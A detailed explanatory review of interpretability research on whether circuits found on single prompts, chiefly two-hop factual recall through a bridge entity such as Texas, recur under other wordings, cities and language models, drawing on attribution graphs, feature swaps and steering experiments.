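# Do mechanisms found on single prompts recur? Two-hop recall, rhyme planning and addition in language models

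## What was found on single prompts, and what would count as finding it again?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its developers train it on text and do not program the steps that lead from a prompt to a prediction, so even they do not know those steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work the steps out from the network's internal activity. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers in this field. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for tracing how a model arrives at one particular token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

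On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity representing Texas between the prompt and the answer, though the word appears in neither. Two-hop recall means answering a question that needs two facts in sequence without writing out the first. The unstated middle answer, here Texas, is the bridge entity.

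Another prompt gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Activity for "rabbit" and "habit" was present at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line, and suppressing this activity changed the ending.

The third case was 36+59. Haiku reached 95 along parallel paths, one giving the rough size of the sum and another its last digit.

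Each of these explanations started from one prompt. Follow-up experiments extended them somewhat, but whether the same mechanism occurs elsewhere is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as the same mechanism.

### From tokens to features

Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. At every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it, and the model makes its prediction from the accumulated vector at the last position. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, while MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers process each position separately, using large collections of artificial neurons.

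Researchers learn little from inspecting neurons one at a time, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a fixed combination of many numbers, that tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

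To find features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's MLP layer using a small number of active features. Theirs was a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. If x is the residual stream at some layer, the activations of that layer's features are

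a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

where W_enc is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitated MLP output at a layer is the sum of what all features at that layer and earlier ones write to it. Training penalises the squared gap between the imitation and the real output, and it also penalises feature activity, which keeps nearly all features silent on any given token. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so a good deal of the MLPs' activity escaped it.

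Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a replacement model, which only roughly approximates the original. On a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy tokens, which the original predicted with at least 80% confidence.

For a single prompt, they recorded the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation, and added it back as fixed "error" terms. They also reused the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it isn't guaranteed to compute that output in the same way.

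### Building and pruning the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output, and by how much. One of Ameisen and colleagues' demonstrations used a fictional organisation: the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph has a node for every active feature, every prompt token, every error term and each likely output token. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

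A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

that is, how active the source is, times how strongly one unit of its activity pushes the target. With attention frozen and the MLPs replaced, these pushes simply add up. The total input to any feature is the sum of its incoming edges, so the graph accounts for all of it (error terms included).

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and discards those with little influence. The default setting removes about 90% of nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one acronym prompt, moving from a lenient threshold to the default cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

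Researchers then label each feature by looking at texts on which it is active, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the example above, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Researchers group them together because only the initial D matters for the acronym. The published diagrams, including the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin, are hand-made summaries of a pruned graph, which itself describes a stand-in for the model. Each diagram is a proposed circuit, which in this literature means the subset of a model's parts, and the links between them, said to produce a behaviour.

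### Steering, patching and probing

To test a proposal, researchers have to return to the original model. One way is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, to see how the output changes. In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues set the features for "Digital" to the negative of their normal value, then did the same for "Analytics". Both interventions affected the later features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted. Some checks of this kind are weaker than they look, because the intervention method can guarantee the predicted effect on features in the layers it covers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

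In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on prompt A, saves the vector at a given layer and position, then runs prompt B with the saved vector in place of B's own. If B's answer moves toward A's, something in that vector matters for the answer. Lindsey and colleagues did much the same with selected features. They replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

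When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features, they had to apply the latter at six times the strength seen on an ordinary prompt. An intervention that strong can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself, so its success is weaker evidence of how the network normally works. Patching in an entire vector at its recorded strength avoids this exaggeration but is less precise, because the vector carries everything the model had computed at that location, not just the item of interest.

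A linear probe reads a model's internal activity without changing it. It is a simple classifier, in effect a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, which a researcher trains on many prompts to predict some property and then tests on new ones. If it succeeds, the property can be read from the activity, but the model may not use it. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night", and a probe at the line break predicts that the second line will end in "-ight". The probe may only have picked up the word "night", which has to be somewhere in the residual stream because the model has just processed it. The same probe would score equally well on a model that did not use the rhyme until the final word. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change that information and see the output change accordingly.

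### Why a graph covers one prompt

A local replacement model takes its error terms and attention patterns from one run on one prompt. These differ on another prompt, so the researcher has to build a new graph. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues use a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the correct option is (B) 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to features active on option B, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Their steering experiments also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they cannot show this either.

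The choice of cases also limits what these findings show. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the figure is hard to quantify precisely. They published successes, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample, and they make no claim about mechanisms beyond those examples. The failures were systematic, since the method does badly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, obscure names, garbled text and answers that copy an earlier word. The figure of a quarter is the tool's success rate, as judged by its makers, and can't be used to estimate how often Haiku recalls a bridge entity or plans a rhyme, because a mechanism may be at work on a prompt whose graph nobody can read.

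### Four steps away from the original prompt

A mechanism recurs when it reappears under changed conditions, and the change can be small or large. The smallest change is new wording, such as putting the city first and the capital last in the Dallas question. A larger change is new content in the same task, such as Oakland instead of Dallas, or 47+28 instead of 36+59. A related task differs more, such as a two-fact question about a singer's birthplace or a sum in a table of accounts. The largest change is to another model. Outside researchers mostly depend on open-weight models for this test, because the published parameters let anyone inspect and alter the internal activity.

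A circuit may fail to transfer even between variants of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split four tasks into 32 variants, found circuits on each variant, and tested them on the other variants of the same task, for 136 pairs of variants across three models. Circuits transferred fully in fewer than half of the pairs. One task required the model to recall information about one of several entities listed in the prompt. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first entity scored 0.93 for faithfulness (how well the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour) on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In 86 of the 136 pairs, transfer worked in only one direction, so whether a mechanism appears to recur can depend on which prompt researchers studied first.

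The opposite danger is finding the same parts everywhere. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be both consistent, meaning that most of its units recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Features that only register "this is a question" would recur on the Oakland prompt and on thousands of others, so their recurrence would not be evidence for two-hop recall.

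### Three things that may recur

The strictest reading of "the same mechanism" is that the same features take part. Lindsey and colleagues compared prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the language-independent part of the circuit, 20 (about three quarters) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (a little over a third) mattered enough to survive pruning in all three graphs.

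On a looser reading, a mechanism has been found again if an intervention worked out on one prompt has the equivalent causal effect on another. The synonym experiment met this standard. Features taken from an English prompt made the model give a French synonym when prompted in French and a Chinese one when prompted in Chinese, though the intervention used the unnatural strength already mentioned.

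The loosest standard for finding a mechanism again is a similar overall pattern. Lindsey and colleagues call the Oakland graph "analogous" to the Dallas graph, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. This compares the shapes of two diagrams after people have grouped and labelled the features.

An invented example shows how far these readings can come apart. Suppose two prompts about currencies yield the following features, with made-up numbers.

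| Role in the graph | "The currency of the country containing Osaka is" | "The currency of the country containing Mumbai is" |
|---|---|---|
| City | 11 (Osaka) | 15 (Mumbai) |
| Country | 42 (Japan) | 58 (India) |
| Kind of answer | 87 (money, in travel guides) | 91 (money, in financial news) |
| Answer | 130 (say "yen") | 144 (say "rupee") |

Drawn as boxes, both graphs run from city to country to currency, so the pattern recurs, but the graphs have no features in common. The city, country and answer features would be expected to differ, since the content changed. But the features in the row for the kind of answer also differ, even though their job was identical. Real transcoders behave this way too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the sharing they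 can detect as a lower bound. Grouping features by hand can instead overstate the sharing, because a broad enough label will make almost any two graphs look alike.

An intervention can help settle the currency case. If replacing feature 42 with feature 58 changes the answer from "yen" to "rupee", the later steps work with either country, which is good reason to call this one mechanism with different contents. If the replacement has no sensible effect, the model may have two separate mechanisms that happen to look alike.

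The strictest reading can hardly be applied between models, because each transcoder learns its own list of features, so feature 42 in one doesn't correspond to feature 42 in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Their numbering within a layer is arbitrary, even for two models with the same design and training data. His minimal standard for calling two circuits the same is that their parts perform the same function, wherever they are in the network. He lists the parts' position in the network, when they appear during training, their relations to other parts, and their geometry as further points of comparison.

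Trott tried the scheme on a very simple component, heads that attend to the preceding token, in four sizes of the open Pythia models with nine random starting points each. In all of them, the heads emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. Their location varied considerably more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes. Even for this component, he measured only where the heads attend, which he considers necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do.

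## Does the Dallas-to-Austin circuit recur with other wordings, cities and models?

A language model could complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" without representing Texas, if it had seen enough similar sentences in training to memorise a link from Dallas to Austin. The correct answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that, on this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both a two-step path through Texas and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Other researchers have since looked for the same circuit in smaller open-weight models, and one study extended the search to all fifty US states.

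### The original experiment in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues first sorted the features in the attribution graph into groups. Some features respond to Dallas, some to the word "capital" and some to Texas. Other groups are easier to recognise by their effect on the output. "Say a capital" features make capital cities in general more likely, and "say Austin" features make Austin more likely.

Two chains lead to "say Austin". One runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin and supplies the place, while the other runs from "capital" to "say a capital" and supplies the kind of answer. The shortcut goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

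The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't redraw the groups to suit the results. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

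The two chains are therefore at least partly separate. But suppressing Dallas is a poor test of how much the model relies on Texas, because the shortcut also starts at Dallas and the intervention weakens both routes. Swapping Texas for California is a better test, because it changed only the state features and left "Dallas" in the prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", so the shortcut was too weak to keep the answer as Austin, at least against an intervention of that strength.

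Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with other places. Places that are not US states needed a stronger injection to change the answer, and the researchers suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling a state. The swaps between US states are therefore better evidence that the later steps of the circuit can work with a different place. All the swaps used one model and the same sentence about Dallas, so they varied the middle of the circuit but not the wording of the question.

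### The same question in small open-weight models

Replication on open-weight models became practical when participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme released Circuit Tracer, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs. It first supported Google DeepMind's Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. It later added support for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The website Neuronpedia runs the same analysis for people who lack the hardware.

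In 2025, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, pooled results from researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. EleutherAI and Goodfire had written their own implementations of the method, so the findings don't all rest on one piece of software. By then users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

One of the featured graphs in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* shows Gemma-2-2B processing the original Dallas prompt. It uses per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the layer they read from. The joint account discusses a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which puts the city before the word "capital" instead of after it. Gemma-2-2B first activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features. It also had shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin, as Haiku did.

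So the same arrangement appeared when both the wording and the model changed. The match is in overall pattern, the loosest of the three standards, and the joint account describes the order of the groups in a single graph.

A small causal result also parallels one in Haiku. In a demonstration of its steering tool, Neuronpedia suppressed the "capital" group on a Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Texas" instead of "Austin". Suppressing "say a capital" in Haiku had also produced an answer that was not a capital.

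Some other circuits in the joint account look less like a sequence of steps. Goodfire studied how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The circuit looks like a collection of separate cues of varying usefulness, whose effects add up to a sensible answer.

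In graphs of addition, the researchers found features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering particular combinations of inputs. They suspect that the transcoder partly causes this, because its training doesn't preserve the geometry of the model's own number representations.

Neither finding concerns Dallas, but both raise the question of how the model combines Texas with "capital" in the second half of the Dallas circuit. Texas features might promote many Texan words while "say a capital" promotes every capital, so that Austin ranks highest because both promote it. Alternatively, the model might have something closer to a table entry for the capital of Texas. Texas is the bridge entity in both accounts, and both predict the results in Haiku, including "Sacramento" after the swap. The experiments are therefore good evidence for a Texas step, but they don't distinguish between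 the two accounts.

### From Dallas to Oakland, feature by feature

If a model handles the Dallas and Oakland prompts by the same mechanism, some groups of features should change and others should stay.

| Role | Dallas prompt | Oakland prompt | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Dallas | Oakland | changes |
| Bridge entity | Texas | California | changes |
| Words of the question | "capital", "state" | "capital", "state" | stays |
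| Kind of answer | say a capital | say a capital | stays |
| Answer | say Austin | say Sacramento | changes |

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, made this comparison in Gemma-2-2B, using a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. Labelling a graph by hand can take an experienced person two hours, so they automated the work. Their program records where each feature is most active on a few short "probe prompts", such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas", and one that peaks on "is", just before "Austin", gets the label "say Austin". The program then groups features that have the same role and label.

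The Dallas and Oakland graphs shared 119 features that had the same label in both. These accounted for 50.6% of the total influence on the output in the Dallas graph and 49.2% in the Oakland graph. Another 55 features appeared only in the Dallas graph, where they accounted for 21.7% of the influence, and 62 appeared only in the Oakland graph, where they accounted for 19.5%. So far, this matches the expected division into a fixed part and a part that depends on the city.

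A further 29 features appeared in both graphs but under different labels. Fifteen of them were "say Austin" features on the first prompt and "say Sacramento" features on the second. Four went from "Texas" to "California", three from "Dallas" to "Oakland", two from "say Texas" to "say California", and one from "Austin" to "Sacramento". That makes 25 sensible changes, and the other four were mismatches. (Birardi and Paulo's text gives 27 sensible changes, but their own breakdown adds up to 25.)

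These 29 features are active in both graphs, so they can hardly represent Austin in particular. They more likely represent something broader, such as a state capital coming next, and the labelling program named them after whichever capital was in the probes. If so, they belong with the features that stay, and the labels make the circuit look more specific to each city than it is. If we count them that way, shared features account for about 63% of the influence in each graph.

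This meets the strictest standard for recurrence because the same features take part, but much of what recurs has little to do with finding a bridge entity. Birardi and Paulo describe the features that kept their labels as mostly structural, responding to prepositions, words like "is", and the operation the question requires. In the first six of Gemma's 26 layers (layers 0 to 5), such features account for 75–100% of the influence.

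### How typical is the Dallas and Oakland pair?

Birardi and Paulo then tested 97 entities in four domains. The correct answer was the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of the painter of a picture. For each entity, they wrote five prompts that worded the same question differently, and they made an attribution graph for each prompt.

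They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number that appear in either. If two graphs have 100 features each and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. The index is therefore lower than the fraction of each graph's features that also appear in the other, which here is 0.5.

| Domain | Pairs | Overall overlap | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
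|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

The overlap was above chance in every domain (p < 0.001). For the US states, an overlap of 0.465 means two graphs of equal size would share a little under two thirds of their features.

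Judging by the numbers of pairs, the 1,592 comparisons are between different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, and not between two wordings about Dallas. Fifty states make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the other three counts likewise match the number of ways to pair 21, 14 and 12 entities. Birardi and Paulo present these figures as a test of stability across wordings, but the results show that features recur when the content changes and don't isolate the effect of wording.

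The study found that when only the wording changed, features peaked on the same token across the five versions 85–98% of the time, depending on the domain. They peaked on the same type of token, either a function word like "is" or a content word like "Texas", 93–99% of the time. A feature therefore tends to respond to the same thing however the question is worded. This is necessary for the circuit to survive rewording, but it doesn't show that the feature has the same effect on the answer each time.

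The overlap by layer fits the division between fixed and changing parts. Among the US states, it falls from 0.543 in the early layers to 0.293 in the late ones. The drop is steepest for products, where early overlap is about three times late overlap. Early features mostly represent the words and structure that prompts in a domain share, and late ones prepare a particular answer. Paintings fit this pattern poorly. Their overlap is slightly higher in the middle layers than in the early ones, and Birardi and Paulo have no explanation for the difference.

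The comparison also showed that Dallas and Oakland are an unusually similar pair, at about the 93rd percentile of US pairs. Using the counts in the previous section, their overlap is 148/265, or 0.56, against the average of 0.465. Birardi and Paulo had based their early analyses on this pair, which led them to overestimate recurrence. They report that the averages over all pairs were 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the numbers they had first published.

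The labels were less consistent outside geography. When a feature appeared in the graphs of two US states, its label was the same 76.6% of the time, changed in a sensible way 16.2% of the time, and was unrelated 7.3% of the time. For books, the share of unrelated labels rose to 39.7%. Birardi and Paulo attribute this largely to their program's trouble with literary names such as "Anna Karenina". That explanation is plausible, but it makes the books figures a poor guide to the model itself.

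All the comparisons are between prompts in the same domain. A high overlap between two state-capital prompts could come from features for two-fact questions or from features for the words "capital", "state" and "is". Telling these apart would require comparing them with prompts that contain the same words but need only one fact, such as "The capital of the state of Texas is".

### Replacing one state with another in Gemma

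Birardi and Paulo also tested whether the features they had labelled have the effects their labels imply. For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, they suppressed features from the first state's graph and amplified the corresponding features from the second's. On a prompt about Fort Wayne, for instance, they replaced Indiana's features with Minnesota's, and Gemma's answer changed from Indianapolis to Saint Paul. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they let the model recompute its attention patterns during the intervention, so later parts of the network could counteract the change.

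The intended capital appeared in 72.8% of the pairs. With random features matched for number and layer, the figure was 0.7%. With the most influential features in each graph, chosen without using the labels, it was 4.2%. The labels therefore identify features that matter for the particular answer, not just features with a lot of influence.

However, 72.8% overstates how often the Texas step recurs. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features (city, state and capital, alone or together) at a range of steering strengths, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. An attempt worked if the target capital appeared anywhere in a short continuation. Many of the successful combinations included features for the target capital, and amplifying those directly makes the model more likely to give that answer, whether or not it goes through the state.

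The closest equivalent of the Haiku experiment is the version that replaced only the state features. At the default strength it succeeded in 24.1% of pairs. Replacing only the capital features succeeded in 19.8%, and only the city features in 8.3%. Replacing the state and capital features together succeeded in 43.6%, but also replacing the city features lowered the rate to 31.5%.

The 24.1% figure is probably an underestimate. The default multiplied the target features by 20, which was often strong enough to garble the output. In one group of 42 failed swaps involving Oklahoma, 37 succeeded with a multiplier of 5. Swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked from almost any starting state, probably because Gemma already gives their capitals a low probability. A failed swap may therefore reflect weak recall of the capital rather than the absence of a step for the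 state.

When Birardi and Paulo replaced Vermont with Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. They conclude that the features labelled "Kansas" seem to stand for cities in Kansas, not for Topeka specifically. This fits the account in which state features promote many words connected with the state and something else has to select the capital.

Removing the original answer was much easier than replacing it. In the US domain, random features removed it in about 84% of pairs, nearly as often as the labelled ones did (92.8%). So if "Austin" disappears when a group of features is suppressed, that is weak evidence for the group's label. The suppression tests on Haiku are more convincing because the answers changed as predicted, to other state capitals in one case and to non-capitals in another.

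Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatic labels with human ones only for the Dallas graph, which has a public version with hand-picked features. When they tried to steer the prompts for the other 49 states towards Austin, they succeeded for 38 states with the hand-picked features and 40 with the automatic ones. A swap amplified only four hand-picked features on average, compared with about 97 features for the automatic method. No swap succeeded when they shuffled the human labels. A small set of well-chosen features was enough to introduce the concept of "Texas" or "Austin" as the model processed prompts about most other states, though this result again counts the best of several combinations.

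### Single neurons in Llama

All the evidence so far depends on transcoders, and similar tools might produce similar-looking graphs whatever the model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided transcoders by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. They argue that neurons had seemed unsuitable partly because researchers measured in the wrong place, at the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are already mixed together. Measured one step earlier, about 200 neurons were enough to account for how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

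They wrote 50 questions of the Dallas type for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about four times the size of Gemma-2-2B. For the Dallas question, the automatic method returned 257 neurons with a sizeable influence on the output. They picked 23 whose descriptions, written by another program, were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

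These match the groups in Haiku, and Arora and colleagues call the match striking because the model and units are different. The match makes it less likely that the pattern is a product of transcoders. But the researchers chose 23 neurons out of 257 when they already knew which groups to look for, and some of the neurons fit their group's name only loosely. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons is described as "words ending in 'un'". Llama again shares the overall pattern with Haiku, but that pattern depends partly on people's choices.

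The steering tests are stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, and every group except "state" changed the model's top answer on the Dallas question. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made Llama output the capitals of other states, as suppressing "Dallas" had done in Haiku. The model still produced a capital but had lost the information about which state was needed.

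One test covered all 50 questions. It varied the activity of the most influential "say a capital" neuron, which responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals, between zero and twice the normal level. In a majority of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This meets the second standard for recurrence, because the same intervention has the equivalent effect on different content. Neuronpedia got the same effect by suppressing the "capital" group.

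It is surprising that a single neuron can do this. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma-2-2B and traced the resulting changes. They note that one transcoder feature rarely changes the answer by itself, because several features share each concept. This neuron may differ because of its role. It helps determine whether the answer is a capital at all, which is the same in all 50 questions, whereas the model needs different information for each state.

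For the same reason, this test provides better evidence about the last step than about the bridge entity. Llama outputs "Texas" when the push towards a capital is removed, which suggests that it had worked out the state but doesn't show that it used the state to find Austin. Scaling existing activity up or down cannot settle this, because it can weaken Texas but cannot replace it with California. The replacement test has worked on Haiku with a handful of places and, much less reliably, on Gemma with many states.

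## How often do models recall two facts in sequence on other kinds of question?

State capitals suit experiments because a model has probably read about all fifty many times. Most two-fact questions are less familiar. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested recent models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-fact questions right and 34% of the three-fact ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

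So recent models can often answer two-hop questions correctly, but far from always. As with the Dallas example, a correct answer doesn't show that the model worked out the intermediate fact.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, gave six open-weight models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers checked separately whether a model could complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is". A model that doesn't know one of these facts will fail the combined question whether or not it can combine facts.

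A model that can recall both facts may still answer "Yoko Ono" without recalling Lennon. It might name Ono whenever a prompt mentions a performer's spouse, because she is famous, or her name might have appeared near the song's title in its training data. Biran and colleagues tried two incomplete prompts, "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if either one produced "Yoko Ono". This filter removed between 10% and 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The questions were built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

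The filter can't catch everything. An association between "Imagine" and Ono might be too weak to produce her name from an incomplete prompt but strong enough to determine the answer to the full one. A stricter filter would discard every question whose subject and answer appear together in the training text, but outside researchers usually can't search that text.

Even with a perfect filter, researchers would only be inferring that the model used the bridge entity. To confirm it, they would need to repeat the Texas-to-California test by replacing Lennon with someone else in the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer becomes that person's spouse.

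### Swapping the bridge entity in newer Claude models

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes such a test on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They used their Jacobian lens to find the bridge entity, instead of transcoders or attribution graphs. The lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer.

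To build the lens, they measured how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t alters the final layer's residual stream at the same position and at every later one. They averaged the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores gives one direction per token. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt, so the direction for "spider" captures activity that tends to make the model output "spider", now or later, across many contexts.

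One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If V holds the two directions side by side and V† is its pseudoinverse, the exchange is

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c is a pair of numbers giving the amount of each direction in h, and σ swaps them. In a made-up example, if h contained 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The rest of h stays the same. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

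In this basic form, the swap inserts "ant" only as strongly as the model had activated "spider", so it avoids the inflated strengths that made some of the earlier interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma hard to interpret.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 two-hop questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

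These are the best available figures on whether the causal result from the Dallas prompt holds for other relations and newer models. In the successful trials, any direct association between webs and the number 8 was too weak to preserve the original answer. Failed trials are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the lens may have represented the bridge entity badly. The lens has directions only for single tokens, and many names are longer than one token.

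The 50 questions are also easy. Sonnet 4.5 answers them almost perfectly without intervention. Opus 4 scored 31% on Greenblatt's questions, which suggests that other sets can be much harder, so the 70% can't be taken as the share of all two-fact questions on which a model uses a bridge entity.

The model was using the bridge entity before it had computed the answer. The researchers tested this by comparing the spider-for-ant swap with a direct swap of 8 for 6, applying both at different depths. The bridge-entity swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If it had worked only because the "spider" direction already partly encoded "8" and the "ant" direction "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

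The researchers then represented each bridge entity without relying on the lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that imply China through various clues, then subtracted the average for all the bridge entities. They split the resulting direction into two parts. One was a combination of 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and the other was the remainder.

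On 90 questions, swapping the small lens part produced the intended answer 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder produced it 28% of the time, but that fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value. A probe trained on the whole direction could therefore detect China mostly from activity that hardly affects the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one representation can be used to recall several different second facts. They made the same France-to-China swap in prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and the model gave the Chinese capital or language, depending on the prompt. These prompts name the country, so they test only the step from the bridge entity to the answer. Across 16 relations, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

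The success rate was highest for countries and low for number words, and most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present in the lens beforehand. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers in some other way, or that the lens directions for number tokens may be a poor fit. If many of Greenblatt's questions involve numbers, as the one about Tesla's age at death does, this method would have the most trouble finding a bridge entity for them, whether or not the model uses one.

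Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the 50 two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed. Performance on trivia questions, translation and sonnet writing also fell sharply, so the two-hop result isn't good evidence that these directions play a special role in chaining facts. The swaps are more informative because the researchers can predict which wrong answer each one should produce.

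### Fifty-two kinds of question in LLaMA-2

In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used many more questions than Gurnee and colleagues and intervened much more gently. They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and ran them on Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One example was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

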